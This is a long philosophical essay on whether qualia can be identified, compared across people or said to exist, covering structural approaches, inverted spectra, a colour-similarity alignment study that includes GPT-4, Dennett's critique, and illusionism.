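Shabasson tests the idea that awareness of an experience can be mistaken by imagining a machine that acts on your brain for ten minutes. On one setting you are in excruciating pain, but your awareness presents it as great pleasure, and you remember it afterwards as pleasure. On the other you feel intense pleasure that seems to you like agony. Shabasson expects that you would choose the first setting. If so, you care only about how the experience seems, and the experience itself plays no role. He argues that the alternative, awareness that can't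 be mistaken, is incoherent too, and concludes that illusionism is probably true.

Many believers in qualia would refuse to choose a setting, because they think that ten minutes that seem delightful throughout are not ten minutes of agony. Shabasson recognises that philosophers who accept Kripke's claim would find the machine inconceivable. His story is a stronger objection to the view that people could be completely wrong about their own pain.

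People can be wrong in less drastic ways. Chalmers holds that a person can have an experience, and be acquainted with it, without forming any concept or belief about it. Knowing it also takes attention and a concept. In his example, a person who expects a burn touches something cold and briefly takes the sensation for heat. In his view, this person has applied an old concept wrongly, and the sensation was cold throughout. If they formed a new concept by attending to the sensation, it would be a concept of the cold feeling. They might coin a word for that feeling and mistakenly tell others that it means a kind of heat.

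## Identifying an experience by its relations to other experiences

A person who can't say what lemon tastes like can usually say that it tastes more like lime than like chocolate. Other people can agree or disagree, although each of them can judge only from their own experience. So people may be able to share the pattern of similarities among their experiences even if they can't share samples. Chalmers allowed for this in his possible exception for concepts of how experiences resemble one another.

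### Structure as the part people can communicate

C. I. Lewis relied on this idea in 1929 in his account of how people understand each other. Moritz Schlick, the German philosopher at the centre of the scientifically minded Vienna Circle, distinguished the form of experience from its content, or intrinsic quality. According to Chalmers's summary of Schlick, people can communicate the form of an experience but not the content (quoted in Kleiner 2019, *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*). Three other members of the Circle, Rudolf Carnap, Hans Hahn and Otto Neurath, made a similar claim about science as a whole. They wrote that optics admits only what is "in principle understandable by a blind man too" (quoted in Georgiev 2020, *Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information*).

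Carnap used a railway map to explain how structure alone can pick something out. The map covers Europe and Asia and shows which stations connect, but it has no names and all its distances are wrong. You could still work out which dot is which city. You would start with the dots where the most lines meet, and if several tied, you would compare their neighbors, and so on. If two dots still came out alike, you could bring in other relations between the cities, such as telephone lines. Carnap thought that if no relation known to science distinguished the two cities, science could not tell them apart.

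In the same book, *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), he tried to do this for experience, starting from basic units and a single relation of remembered similarity between them. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman took up the project and wanted to map each category of qualia so that more similar qualia lie closer together. *Nelson Goodman's qualia and the Discrete Cat Mapping* (Iommi Amunátegui, 2013) explains that Goodman also used likeness to mark off the categories. A series of shades, each matching the one before, can connect any two colours, but no such series connects a colour to a sound.

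### Kleiner's definitions

Kleiner gives the idea a mathematical form. He starts with a class of experiencing subjects, meaning whichever beings the researchers have chosen to study and regard as conscious. He defines an experience as all the impressions, feelings, thoughts, perceptions and so on that a subject has at a particular instant, and an aspect of experience as any feature, part, property or element of it.

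An aspect of experience is non-collatable if no reasonable method can establish its identity across different subjects in the class. Kleiner defines qualia as the non-collatable aspects of a subject's experience. His example is two people looking at a clear sky. They can check that they both call it "blue" and that the same wavelengths reach their eyes, and they might find similar neurons active in their brains. Kleiner thinks none of this shows whether the sky looks the same to both of them, so their colour experiences are qualia.

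Under this definition, whether an experience is a quale depends on which methods people have. If somebody found a reasonable way of matching colour experiences between people, those experiences would stop being qualia in Kleiner's sense, though they would feel the same and would still be qualia in the broad sense.

Kleiner then makes two assumptions. The first is that people can recognise, to some extent, a quale they have had before, as when somebody finds that artificial strawberry flavour tastes just like a strawberry. They can therefore label each of their qualia. Kleiner requires only a subjective impression that the earlier and present qualia are identical, which Wittgenstein's diarist also had.

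A person with many labelled qualia is a little better off than the diarist. Suppose you have always found that taste B lies between tastes A and C. If you now label a taste "B" and it seems nothing like A, you have a reason to think you mislabelled it. Goodman thought that identifying a quale from one moment to the next is "in a sense" a decree, and that people correct their decrees when a set of them leads to difficulties. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that the other labels and the judgements of likeness also rest on what seems right to you, but your judgements can now at least conflict with one another.

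Kleiner also assumes that people can match the relations among their qualia even though they can't match the qualia themselves. For example, two qualia can be more or less similar, and one can be a more intense version of another. A referee questioned whether people can match these relations, and Kleiner answered that his method leaves out any relation they can't match. He calls the labels together with the relations an experience space. Its elements are labels rather than experiences because he doesn't want to assume that anybody can refer to another person's qualia.

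Two people might use the same labels for different qualia. To measure this ambiguity, Kleiner considers all the ways of reassigning the labels, which he calls relabellings. Relabellings never change the labels for collatable aspects. If people ignore the relations between qualia, they may use any relabelling that gives different qualia different labels. If they take the relations into account, they may use only relabellings that preserve all of them, which mathematicians call the automorphisms of the space. The labels that a given label can turn into under these relabellings form its equivalence class, and a statement about somebody's qualia makes sense to other people only up to these classes.

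### Four tastes

Suppose you and a friend can each taste only what comes out of your own sealed box, and each box produces four tastes. You call yours A, B, C and D, and your friend does the same without knowing what yours are like. In your first letters, you tell each other only that there are four tastes. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways of pairing your tastes with your friend's, and you have no reason to prefer any of them.

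Now you both report how different the tastes seem, as distances. In both boxes, AB, BC, CD and DA are 1, and AC and BD are 1.4. The tastes are arranged like the corners of a square, with A opposite C and B opposite D. A square has four rotations, including the one that leaves it unchanged, and four reflections, so 8 of the 24 pairings preserve every distance. Any taste of yours could still correspond to any taste of your friend's. But if your friend writes "I tasted A and then B", you know that the two tastes are at neighbouring corners. Kleiner's classes apply to sequences as well as to single labels.

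Next, suppose that the distance AB is 2 in both boxes. The most different pair in your box must match the most different pair in your friend's, so A and B either stay as they are or swap. If they swap, C and D must swap too, because C is 1 away from B but 1.4 away from A. That leaves 2 pairings.

Finally, raising DA to 1.5 makes A the only taste with one neighbour at 2 and another at 1.5. B is the neighbour at 2, D is the neighbour at 1.5, and C is the remaining taste, so only one pairing is left.

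| Distances | Pairings that preserve them | What your A could correspond to |
|---|---|---|
| None reported | 24 | A, B, C or D |
| AB = BC = CD = DA = 1, AC = BD = 1.4 | 8 | A, B, C or D |
| The same, but AB = 2 | 2 | A or B |
| The same, but AB = 2 and DA = 1.5 | 1 | A only |

You have now learned from letters alone which of your friend's tastes plays the role that A plays for you. This improves on the letters in the earlier story, in which owners could only compare one private taste with another. You still don't know whether your friend's taste feels like A.

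Kleiner suggests that where only one labelling fits, scientists can study the aspects of experience that the labels stand for. But for colour he also assumes that everyone in the class has the same set of possible experiences. Without an assumption like that, a unique pairing doesn't show that the paired qualities are the same. If your friend's box produced four smells instead of tastes, and the smells happened to be the same distances apart as your tastes, the pairing would be just as exact. Your taste of lemon might then correspond to the smell of coffee, but nobody would conclude that they felt the same.

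### The inverted spectrum and the shape of colour space

The idea behind Norma and Abby, the supposed spectrum inverts, goes back to the seventeenth century. John Locke wrote in 1689 that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and would sort flowers equally well. Nobody could know of the difference, Locke said, because "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* quotes an earlier passage by the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, who imagined people born with eyes that made them see as blue what others call green. They would think they saw what everyone else saw, he said, because they would always have heard that colour called green.

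Locke's story requires that colours can trade places without changing the relations between them, as the corners of the square can. This looks possible at first, because painters and scientists often arrange the hues in a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow, and a half turn swaps each hue with its opposite.

Some turns of the hue circle would be noticed. Some shades of red look like pure red, with no blue or yellow in them, but every orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow. A person whose reds all looked orange would presumably describe pure red as a mixture. Half a turn avoids this problem because it replaces each pure hue with another pure hue and each mixture with another mixture. But it changes only hue, and colours also differ in how light and how vivid they are.

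Yellows are most vivid when light, whereas reds and blues are most vivid when darker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains that an inverted person would therefore judge the most vivid "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellow", the reverse of what other people judge. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. If the inverted person's experiences of the first range had to fit into the second, they would fail to tell some bluish reds apart. So Locke was wrong that an inversion could never be detected, if he meant a half-turn of the hue circle in somebody whose vision was otherwise normal.

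The psychologist Stephen Palmer pointed out that three other inversions avoid the trouble with light yellows. One exchanges red with green, another exchanges both blue with yellow and black with white, and the third makes all three exchanges. But these inversions have other difficulties. Exchanging red with green doesn't solve the problem of counting the hues. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a colour of its own, but dark blue just looks blue. Pink seems quite different from a vivid bluish red, whereas a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one. Human colour space begins to look like the last version of the four tastes, in which only one labelling fits.

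*An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* (Sundström 2002) describes how philosophers have used the relations between colour experiences in arguments about spectrum inversion. An undetectable inversion requires two sets of colour experiences with the same structure but different intrinsic qualities. If colour space has no symmetry, there is no such inversion.

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replied that it doesn't matter whether human colour vision has the right symmetry, as long as some possible creature's vision does. People know from photographs and films what it is like to see only black, white and greys, and somebody who always saw that way might have the greys reversed. Block argued similarly that there could be people much like us whose colours lacked the awkward asymmetries. This is a good reply if the question is whether a theory of mind is true of every possible creature,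 which was Block's concern, but it doesn't help to establish whether any actual people have inverted spectra. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon have argued that every possible space of qualities must be asymmetrical. If they are right, Shoemaker's creatures are impossible.

We can raise the worry more simply by supposing that Abby has an entirely different set of qualities from Norma, arranged in the same asymmetric way. Abby's light yellows would be as vivid as Norma's, and her dark yellows would look like a separate colour, but Norma would never have experienced any of Abby's qualities. The asymmetries count against an exchange, in which Abby has the same qualities as Norma but gets them from different things, but not against this kind of replacement. Many people will find a replacement harder to imagine than an exchange, because they can't call any of the new qualities to mind. That isn't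 much of an argument against it, since people can't imagine the qualities of a bat's experience either.

### Whether comparing qualia makes sense

The logical positivists, including Schlick, accepted the verification principle and sometimes gave the inverted spectrum as an example of a meaningless statement. The German logician Gottlob Frege, who was not a positivist, thought that "red", used for a sense impression, applies only within the speaker's own consciousness, because nobody can bring two people's impressions together in one mind. Shoemaker called the claim that it makes no sense to compare qualia between people the "Frege-Schlick view". He rejected it, and his *Content, Character, and Color II* (2002) assumes that two equally good perceivers of colour could in principle have inverted spectra.

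The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended the Frege-Schlick view in "Comparing Qualia across Persons". According to Lycan (2007), the paper disputes Shoemaker's argument that questions comparing different people's qualia have determinate answers.

According to Stalnaker, when people talk about what an experience is like, they are talking about how it relates to the same person's other experiences, not about a property it would have on its own. Speaks (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of phenomenal character*, explains how this view lets Stalnaker accept that a lemon has a felt quality for you and for your friend without accepting that the two qualities must be either the same or different.

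Stalnaker illustrates this with a relational theory of space, on which there is nothing more to places than the distances between things. If two universes with no path between them each contain a table two metres from a door, the tables are in similar positions, but on this theory it makes no sense to ask whether they are in the same place. His other analogy is utility, a measure of how much a person prefers one thing to another. Economists may be able to say that you prefer pears to apples more strongly than you prefer apples to plums, but many doubt that there is any fact about whether a pear gives you more utility than it gives your friend.

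Stalnaker also thinks that a paradox of Shoemaker's supports his view. The paradox assumes that whether one person's experiences feel the same depends on whether that person can tell them apart, and that whether two people's experiences feel the same depends on the underlying physical states. Suppose brain states P and Q underlie two experiences that Norma can't tell apart but Abby can. By the first assumption, P and Q feel the same in Norma. By the second, each feels the same in Abby as it does in Norma. So P and Q feel the same in Abby, which contradicts the first assumption because she can tell them apart.

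Stalnaker avoids the problem by giving up the comparison between Norma and Abby. A physicalist could instead say that P on its own is too small a part of the brain to compare. If Abby can distinguish P from Q and Norma can't, their brains must differ somewhere, and the difference may well affect how P feels. Speaks offers another option, close to what Stalnaker calls the common-sense view. On this view, people clearly grasp how an experience seems to them at a given time, even if they find it hard to put into words. For somebody else's experience to have the same felt quality, it would have to seem *this* way to them, whatever its physical basis.

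Most people would say this, but "this way" raises the same difficulty as "this pain" did when Wittgenstein's man said it while striking himself on the breast. People who accept Chalmers's pure concepts will see no difficulty. So the dispute over the Frege-Schlick view largely depends on whether pointing inward can pick out an experience. Stalnaker also has to resist Block's argument from the innocuous kind of colour inversion to the dangerous kind.

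If Stalnaker is right, two people whose tastes have the same pattern need not worry that lemons secretly taste different to each of them. "The taste of lemon" would mean the same thing for both of them, a position in that pattern. In the case of the square, there would be no fact about whether your A was your friend's A or your friend's B.

### Matching colours without using their names

For decades researchers have asked people how similar different colours look and made maps from the answers. When they compared two people's maps, they usually assumed that a red patch gives both people corresponding experiences. Anybody who worries about Norma and Abby will object that this assumes what is in question. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, compared the maps without this assumption, much as you and your friend did with the four tastes.

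The researchers recruited participants online, 426 with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind and whose answers to a screening test agreed with that report. They used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Each person judged the dissimilarity of at most 162 pairs, far too few to map one person's colours. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 randomly chosen people, did the same for another 128, and compared the two groups. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups.

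For each group they worked out a set of points, one for each colour, whose distances best fitted the judgements. Then they removed the colour names and searched for the best way of laying one group's points over the other's, using a technique called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for the matching that makes this total as small as possible, adding over all colours i and j in one group and k and l in the other:

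(Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Γᵢₖ × Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in one group, D′ₖₗ is the distance between k and l in the other, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the matching links i with k. The total is small when colours that are far apart for one group are matched with colours that are far apart for the other. With the four tastes, eight matchings of the square would give a total of zero, but only one would in the last version. With 93 colours there are too many matchings to try them all, so the researchers ran the search 200 times from different starting points and kept the best result. They put the names back only after the search, to check whether, for example, one group's crimson was matched with the other's.

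| Groups compared | Same colour was the likeliest match | Same colour among the three likeliest | Same colour among the five likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Two groups of people with typical vision matched about half the colours exactly, and most of the rest went to close neighbours. Colour-blind groups matched one another at least as well. But when the researchers matched a typical group with a colour-blind one, they did little better than chance. Yet in one such pair, the two sets of distances had a fairly high correlation of 0.66. The maps differed mainly in that reds and greens lay close together for the colour-blind group, and this was apparently enough to prevent a good match.

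With this method, researchers could in principle detect a difference like Dalton's from judgements of similarity alone, without any colour names.

The results are about groups. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, said in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that they could conclude nothing about individual differences because they had not aligned any two individuals. If a small fraction of people are spectrum inverts, as Nida-Rümelin argues, averaging would hide their answers. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison between individuals would need more than 4,000 judgements from each person, and they plan to collect that many.

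The judgements may also reflect more than how colours look. Someone who knows that scarlet and crimson are both kinds of red might rate them as more alike for that reason. Testing people who know few colour words would help, and researchers have begun to do so. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a touch-panel version in which children as young as three rate how similar nine colours are on a four-point scale, using very little language.

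The philosopher Keith Allen complains in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that the findings have been oversold. He reports that *New Scientist* called the study "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same experiences of colour. Kawakita and colleagues are more careful, and treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. This seems right, because replacing all of Abby's qualities would leave the match unchanged.

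They also conjecture that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. This is plausible for the colours affected, since a person for whom red and green look almost alike can't be having both of the experiences that Norma has. It is less obvious that all their other colours must differ too. Allen thinks a single difference changes relationships throughout the structure, so somebody who sees red differently from you also sees every other colour differently. Whether this is right depends on what makes a quality the one it is. If your friend loses taste D, the distances between A, B and C stay the same, and it would be strange if the taste of A had to change. But if each quality is nothing but its relations to all the others, the taste of A would have to change, and two people who differed in one taste would share none.

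The researchers propose to reduce the remaining ambiguity by collecting more relations, including those between the senses. People might be able to say whether a musical note is more like one colour than another, and they would presumably say that it is more like other notes than like any colour. This would resolve the case of the friend whose box produced smells, since a larger map would show the smells among other smells. It would still not detect a case in which every experience was replaced at once.

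### Newman's objection

How much can people learn from one another if they can communicate only the pattern of their experiences? The British mathematician Max Newman raised a similar question in 1928 about Bertrand Russell's claim that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that, for a logician, a relation is just a set of pairs, so if you have enough things, you can always find relations among them with any structure you like. If you are told only that some relation with a certain structure exists, you learn only how many things there are.

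Any four objects can be related in exactly the same structure as the four tastes. For example, we can label four coins A, B, C and D, and assign 2 to the pair AB, 1.5 to DA, 1 each to BC and CD, and 1.4 to the other two pairs. If "the taste of lemon" meant only "whatever occupies position A in this pattern", it would then apply to coin A.

The natural reply is that the pattern must be one of how alike experiences seem to the person having them. Coins don't seem alike or unlike to one another. Carnap faced the same difficulty and required his basic relation to be "founded", meaning roughly a natural relation that people can experience. That requirement keeps the claim from being trivial. The claim wasn't trivial in the colour experiments either, where the relation was judged similarity. Groups with typical colour vision could have failed to match one another, and they did fail to match colour-blind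 groups.

But this reply requires people to share the meaning of "seems alike", itself a term for something in experience, before they can use the method to share the meaning of any other such term. A pattern can't define "seems alike", because Newman's objection would then return. If two people made their maps with different relations, the maps might match perfectly without showing that their experiences were alike.

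People can probably share the meaning of "seems alike" more easily than that of "the taste of lemon". Adults can teach a child to use "alike" for shirts and pebbles, which everyone can inspect, and then for tastes. Similarity also affects what people do, since they confuse similar things and take longer to sort them. If somebody called two tastes very different but could never tell them apart in a blind tasting, others would suspect that he meant something odd by "different". No comparable test exists for the quality of a single taste. Describing experiences by their relations therefore replaces thousands of words whose meanings nobody can check with one or two that people can partly check.

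A sceptic can still say that likeness might feel different to different people. That may be true, but it is a smaller problem for the method than the corresponding doubt about lemons, because the method depends on people ordering their experiences in the same way. They can do that even if noticing a likeness feels different to each of them.

### A pattern without experience

The same researchers applied their technique to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and found that its judgements of colour similarity could be aligned with those of people with typical colour vision. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that its judgements did not align with those of colour-blind participants, and only about 1% of the colours matched. GPT-4 learned largely from text by people, most of whom have typical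 colour vision, so people's descriptions of colour probably contain much of the pattern of similarities between colours. Blind people can also learn a good deal of this pattern from such descriptions.

Kawakita and colleagues say explicitly that they don't take this to show that language models are conscious or have humanlike qualia, and Allen agrees that it doesn't follow. Somebody who thinks that structure is all there is to a quale can accept that anything with the pattern has the qualia, or say that only a pattern among experiences counts. The first option looks unattractive if the pattern can be found among coins. The second is more sensible, but they need some other way of knowing that a system has experiences before they can use the pattern to find out which ones.

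A list of examples such as Schwitzgebel's can tell readers what sort of thing an experience is, and relations can then help two readers match up their particular experiences. Somebody who didn't know what "experience" meant couldn't learn it from a table of distances between experiences, because the same numbers could be train fares between towns. Kleiner's method follows this order, since he begins by choosing which beings to treat as conscious and defines everything else relative to them.

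## Whether "qualia" names one thing, several or nothing

People can teach a word, correct one another's use of it, and still be wrong to think that it names something. "Élan vital" stood for a life force that living things were supposed to have and stones to lack. Anyone could learn which things were said to have it, but there was no such force. A word can also name different things for different speakers, as "fruit" does for the cook and the botanist. Or it can have no definite referent, like Schwitzgebel's "planimal", which applies to oaks and trout but whose meaning doesn't settle whether it applies to snails. Critics have found each of these faults in "qualia" or in the related words "phenomenal" and "conscious".

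### The coffee tasters

Dennett grants in "Quining Qualia" that conscious experience is real and has properties, but he denies that any of these properties is special in the ways people have claimed for qualia. Suppose you notice that your orange juice tastes less sweet after pancakes and maple syrup. It seems innocent to then think of "the way the juice tastes to me now" as something you could separate from its causes, from whether you like it and from anything you might say about it. Dennett thinks the mistake begins with this step, because he doubts that any property would be left after the separation.

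Dennett describes two Maxwell House coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who make sure that the coffee's flavour stays the same from year to year. After six years, Chase admits that he no longer enjoys the coffee. He says it tastes the same as ever, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn has also stopped enjoying it, but he says his standards haven't changed. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his tasting equipment, so the coffee no longer tastes to him as it used to.

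Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed too slowly for Chase to notice, which would put him in the position Sanborn describes. Sanborn may have raised his standards without noticing and be misremembering the old taste, much as people returning to their childhood classroom find the desks smaller than they remember. Or both the taste and the standards may have shifted a little.

Tests could help check Chase's and Sanborn's accounts. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he tasted a few minutes ago, nobody should trust his memory of how one tasted six years ago. If physiologists found a fault close to Sanborn's taste buds, that would support his story. But behavioural tests can't cleanly separate how the coffee tastes to Chase from how he judges it, because everything he says or does reflects both.

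Dennett then imagines that a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase gradually adapts until he calls sugar sweet again and his old food preferences return. Even if physiologists discovered that he adapted through a change in how his brain compares new tastes with remembered ones, two possibilities would remain. Sugar might still taste salty to him, with his memories changed to match, or the comparison might happen before the taste reaches consciousness, so that sugar tastes sweet to him again. Dennett thinks neither the physiology nor Chase's introspection could show which is true.

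So Chase is guessing when he says the taste has stayed the same. This is a good argument against the view that people can't be wrong about whether their qualia have changed. It is weaker against someone who claims only that the coffee either tastes the same to Chase or doesn't, and that he may never find out which.

Dennett answers that it isn't clear what "the same taste" would mean. When Chase tells his wife his story, she replies that adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might similarly say that nobody could come to love the taste of their first sip, so the taste they now love must be a different one. If Chase's dislike is part of the taste, the taste depends on his reactions and is not an intrinsic property. If it isn't, Chase has to separate the two, which he can't do reliably. Dennett asks his readers which they meant by "that taste". He thinks most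 people never had to choose, and concludes that the everyday concept is confused.

This shows that "the taste of Maxwell House" is unclear in one respect. As with the echidna, attending to a sip doesn't settle whether the phrase covers the flavour alone or the flavour together with the pleasure. But speakers can clear this up in a sentence or two, and a phrase with an unclear boundary can still refer to something. Dennett compares taste to the experience of people who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down. After several days they adapt, and it seems pointless to insist that either their visual field has turned back over or the rest of their mind has turned upside down to match. That is a reason to doubt that every question about sameness of experience has an answer, but some may still have one. Dennett imagines a pill that makes him like cauliflower, and even he says that it hasn't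 made cauliflower taste like chocolate cake.

### What Dennett thinks people point to

Dennett allows that inward pointing can pick something out. He imagines reading descriptions of the osprey's cry in bird books and then hearing one for the first time. He thinks "So that's what it sounds like", and calls what he has heard "S". It seems to him that he has named a quality that no description could convey. But he can't yet say whether a cry half an octave higher would also be S, or whether the same cry would sound the same to him tomorrow. On his account, he has discovered that he can detect some property of sounds, and he can refer to it only as the property he detected on that occasion.

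Dennett compares the phrase "the taste of lemon" to an old spy trick. Two spies tear the top of a Jello box in half and each keeps a piece, so that they can recognise each other when they meet. The torn edge is so irregular that nobody could describe it fully. The easiest way to describe the shape of one piece is to hold up the other and say "the shape that fits this". He thinks "the taste of lemon" similarly refers to a complicated public property by way of the speaker's own capacity to respond to it.

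If he is right, people can find out whether they mean the same thing by testing whether they respond to the same things across a wide range of conditions. They can also learn to describe what once seemed indescribable. The sound of an open guitar string may seem simple, but if you sound its octave harmonic and pluck the open string again, you can hear the harmonic in the note.

Dennett's account explains well why tastes are so hard to put into words. Believers in qualia will say that it changes the subject, because Dennett's word refers to something about ospreys or coffee, and they wanted a word for what hearing or tasting is like. Dennett would reply that they can't say what that is without going back to the four traditional properties.

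### Illusionism and the choice to drop a word

Illusionists agree that people see colours and feel pain, but they deny that these experiences have the felt qualities they seem to have. *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness* (Niikawa 2021) quotes Frankish as saying that experiences have no such properties, "whether physical or non-physical". On this view, people think otherwise because introspection misrepresents their own states, and "qualia", in the sense that Frankish objects to, names something that only seems to exist.

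*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses the example of élan vital, or life force, to explain the wider tradition that illusionism belongs to. Once scientists understood metabolism, cells and genes, they had no use for the concept, so they dropped it rather than concluding that the life force was biochemistry. By contrast, they kept the word "heat" when they learned that heat was the motion of molecules.

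Discoveries about living things didn't force scientists to drop the term "élan vital". Dennett admits that someone could use it as a name for DNA, though he thinks this would be foolish given the term's bad reputation. In a note, he says that the choice between denying that something exists and identifying it with something physical is often a tactical one about how best to enlighten confused people. So his claim that there are no qualia is partly advice about which word to use.

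Whether "qualia" names anything may depend on how the speaker learned the word. Frankish thinks people acquire the concept of phenomenal consciousness through a kind of language game in which they think of how coffee smells, wonder where the colour of an after-image is, imagine people with inverted spectra, and learn from science that colours are really "in" us. They also hear that these properties are ineffable, intrinsic and radically private. Someone who has absorbed all of this may well mean something that doesn't exist, whereas a person who learned the word only from examples like the smell of coffee probably means something real. Frankish accepted Schwitzgebel's definition by examples for much this reason.

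### Words that explain only one another

Mandik's complaint about "phenomenal" applies equally to "qualia". A philosopher may define qualia as phenomenal properties, define those as the properties that determine what it is like to have an experience, and then explain "what it is like" by referring to qualia again. Mandik thinks these terms have too little content for asserting or denying that qualia exist to be informative. This is a criticism of illusionists as well as believers, since Frankish needs the word to mean something before he can deny that anything fits it.

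We can escape the circle if one of the phrases belongs to ordinary English. Niikawa reports that philosophers disagree about whether "what it is like" does. David Lewis and Alex Byrne treated it as a technical phrase, and if they are right, it must itself be explained before we can use it to explain anything else. Daniel Stoljar and Jonathan Farrell think it is an everyday phrase. In Stoljar's analysis, there is something it is like to have a headache if you feel some way because you have one. Most people who have never read philosophy would understand that. Examples such as Schwitzgebel's are another way out, since a reader can pinch the back of their hand without first knowing what "phenomenal" means.

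*Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism* argues that "conscious" is indeterminate in a less drastic way. A posteriori physicalists, such as Papineau, think that pain is a physical state, although nobody could discover this just by thinking about the concept. They can agree with illusionists on all the physical facts about a person in pain, yet the physicalists say that the person is conscious and the illusionists say that the person is not. According to the paper, the meaning of "conscious" leaves open how much something must satisfy to count as conscious, and each side makes the word precise in its own way.

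This seems plausible for two groups of physicalists, but it can't explain every disagreement about consciousness, because dualists disagree with both groups about what the world contains.

### Anthis's argument

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, tries to show without relying on intuitions that consciousness doesn't exist in the sense that most discussions assume. Anthis counts a property as existing only if someone with all the relevant knowledge could sort nearly everything by whether, and how far, it has that property. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as "something it is like to be" a thing, are too imprecise to settle whether a computer program is conscious, even for someone who understood every detail of how it worked. Yet people who ask whether a program is conscious assume that the question has a correct answer. By Anthis's definition of existence, then, the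 property of consciousness doesn't exist.

Anthis applies the same reasoning to definitions by pointing. Suppose someone shows you circles, triangles and squiggles on a sheet of paper, points to one shape and says "That is a baltad". You can't tell which other shapes are baltads. If the speaker has no definition in mind, pointing to a hundred more wouldn't help. You would know that this one baltad exists, but there would be no property of being a baltad. Likewise, Anthis accepts that you can refer to your own experience, but says you learn nothing from this about which other things are conscious.

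The baltad example is less damaging than it looks. People learn "furniture" and "pink" from examples too, and they mostly agree about new cases. Anthis says that people could discover whether a lump of ore was gold only after they had defined gold as an element with a certain atomic number. On Kripke's account, the word "gold" already referred to that element before anyone knew its chemistry. If your experiences share a nature, as samples of gold do, someone who knew everything would know which other creatures had it too. Nobody has shown whether they do share one, and Anthis's argument requires showing that they don't.

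The other objection is that many imprecise words name things that exist. A reader commenting on SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness semanticism*, a blog post about the paper, points out that shades of yellow vary and that people disagree about where the Appalachian Mountains end, yet nobody denies that yellow things or the Appalachians exist. Anthis accepts that wetness and brightness don't exist in the sense the paper defines. They exist in the looser, everyday sense, as clusters of similar cases, and consciousness could exist in that sense too. Anthis recommends that people keep using the word "consciousness". The blog's author agrees with Anthis about what exists but thinks that summing it up as "consciousness doesn't exist" only confuses people.

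### Six ways to define phenomenal consciousness

Niikawa starts from a puzzle about the debate itself. Many philosophers think nobody could reasonably doubt that there is phenomenal consciousness, and some able philosophers do doubt it. He suspects that they are using the term in different senses. To test this, he takes the "what it is like" definition and five further ideas that people use to explain the term, and asks of each whether there is a good reason to doubt that anything fits it. He uses Stoljar's version of the first and adds the others to it one at a time. One of the five, the set of thought experiments about zombies, inverted spectra and Mary, has two versions. It can mean that experiences really are different from anything physical or functional, or only that they seem to be. (Zombies, in these thought experiments, are creatures that function exactly like people but have no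 experiences.)

| What the definition says about a feeling | Can someone reasonably doubt that anything fits? |
|---|---|
| There is some way the person feels | No |
| The person can also attend to it and name it | No |
| It also seems different from anything physical or functional | No |
| It also really is different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
| It also includes colours, tastes and smells as people experience them | No |
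| It is also ineffable, intrinsic or radically private | Yes |
| Also, if it appears to someone that they feel something, they do | Only if the definition also makes the feeling non-physical, or ineffable and so on |

Niikawa's example of inward pointing is a person who attends to a severe pain on one side of the head and decides to call that kind of pain "baking headache". He assumes that this can work and, following the philosopher Irwin Goldstein, holds that such a definition need not be private. He leaves open whether the nature of the pain or the person's ability to recognise it determines which other pains count as the same kind. If inward pointing did not work, he says, people would lose only that way of explaining the term, and the definition based on how a person feels would be unaffected.

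Niikawa concludes that the dispute between illusionists and their opponents is about the meaning of "phenomenal consciousness". Illusionists include in its meaning that phenomenal consciousness is different from anything physical or functional, and their opponents don't. He adds that the dispute still matters, because researchers have to decide how to use the term.

Niikawa's survey shows how much can depend on a single clause in a definition. But his verdict doesn't fit Frankish's own statement very well. Frankish denies that experiences have any phenomenal properties, even physical ones. If he objected only to non-physical properties, he would have no reason to disagree with Papineau, who thinks that phenomenal properties are physical. Niikawa also has to guess at several points what illusionists would say about definitions they haven't discussed, although his guesses are reasonable.

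Even if "qualia" has several senses, it doesn't follow that it refers to several things. Suppose one speaker uses it for how experiences feel, and another uses it for how they feel only if this is non-physical. If felt qualities are non-physical, both speakers refer to the same qualities. If they aren't, the first speaker refers to them and the second refers to nothing. By contrast, the cook's and the botanist's uses of "fruit" both apply to something.

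### Whether pointing guarantees a referent

Galen Strawson calls the denial that phenomenal consciousness exists "the silliest claim ever made". Balog finds illusionism "extraordinarily implausible" because it conflicts with people's awareness of their own minds. She suggests that it appeals to people when they think about minds from the outside, as a scientist does. From that perspective, a creature has no independent way to check what its introspection tells it, so it seems possible that its introspection is wrong. Nida-Rümelin thinks illusionists only believe they are denying phenomenal consciousness, because they have a distorted idea of what it is supposed to be.

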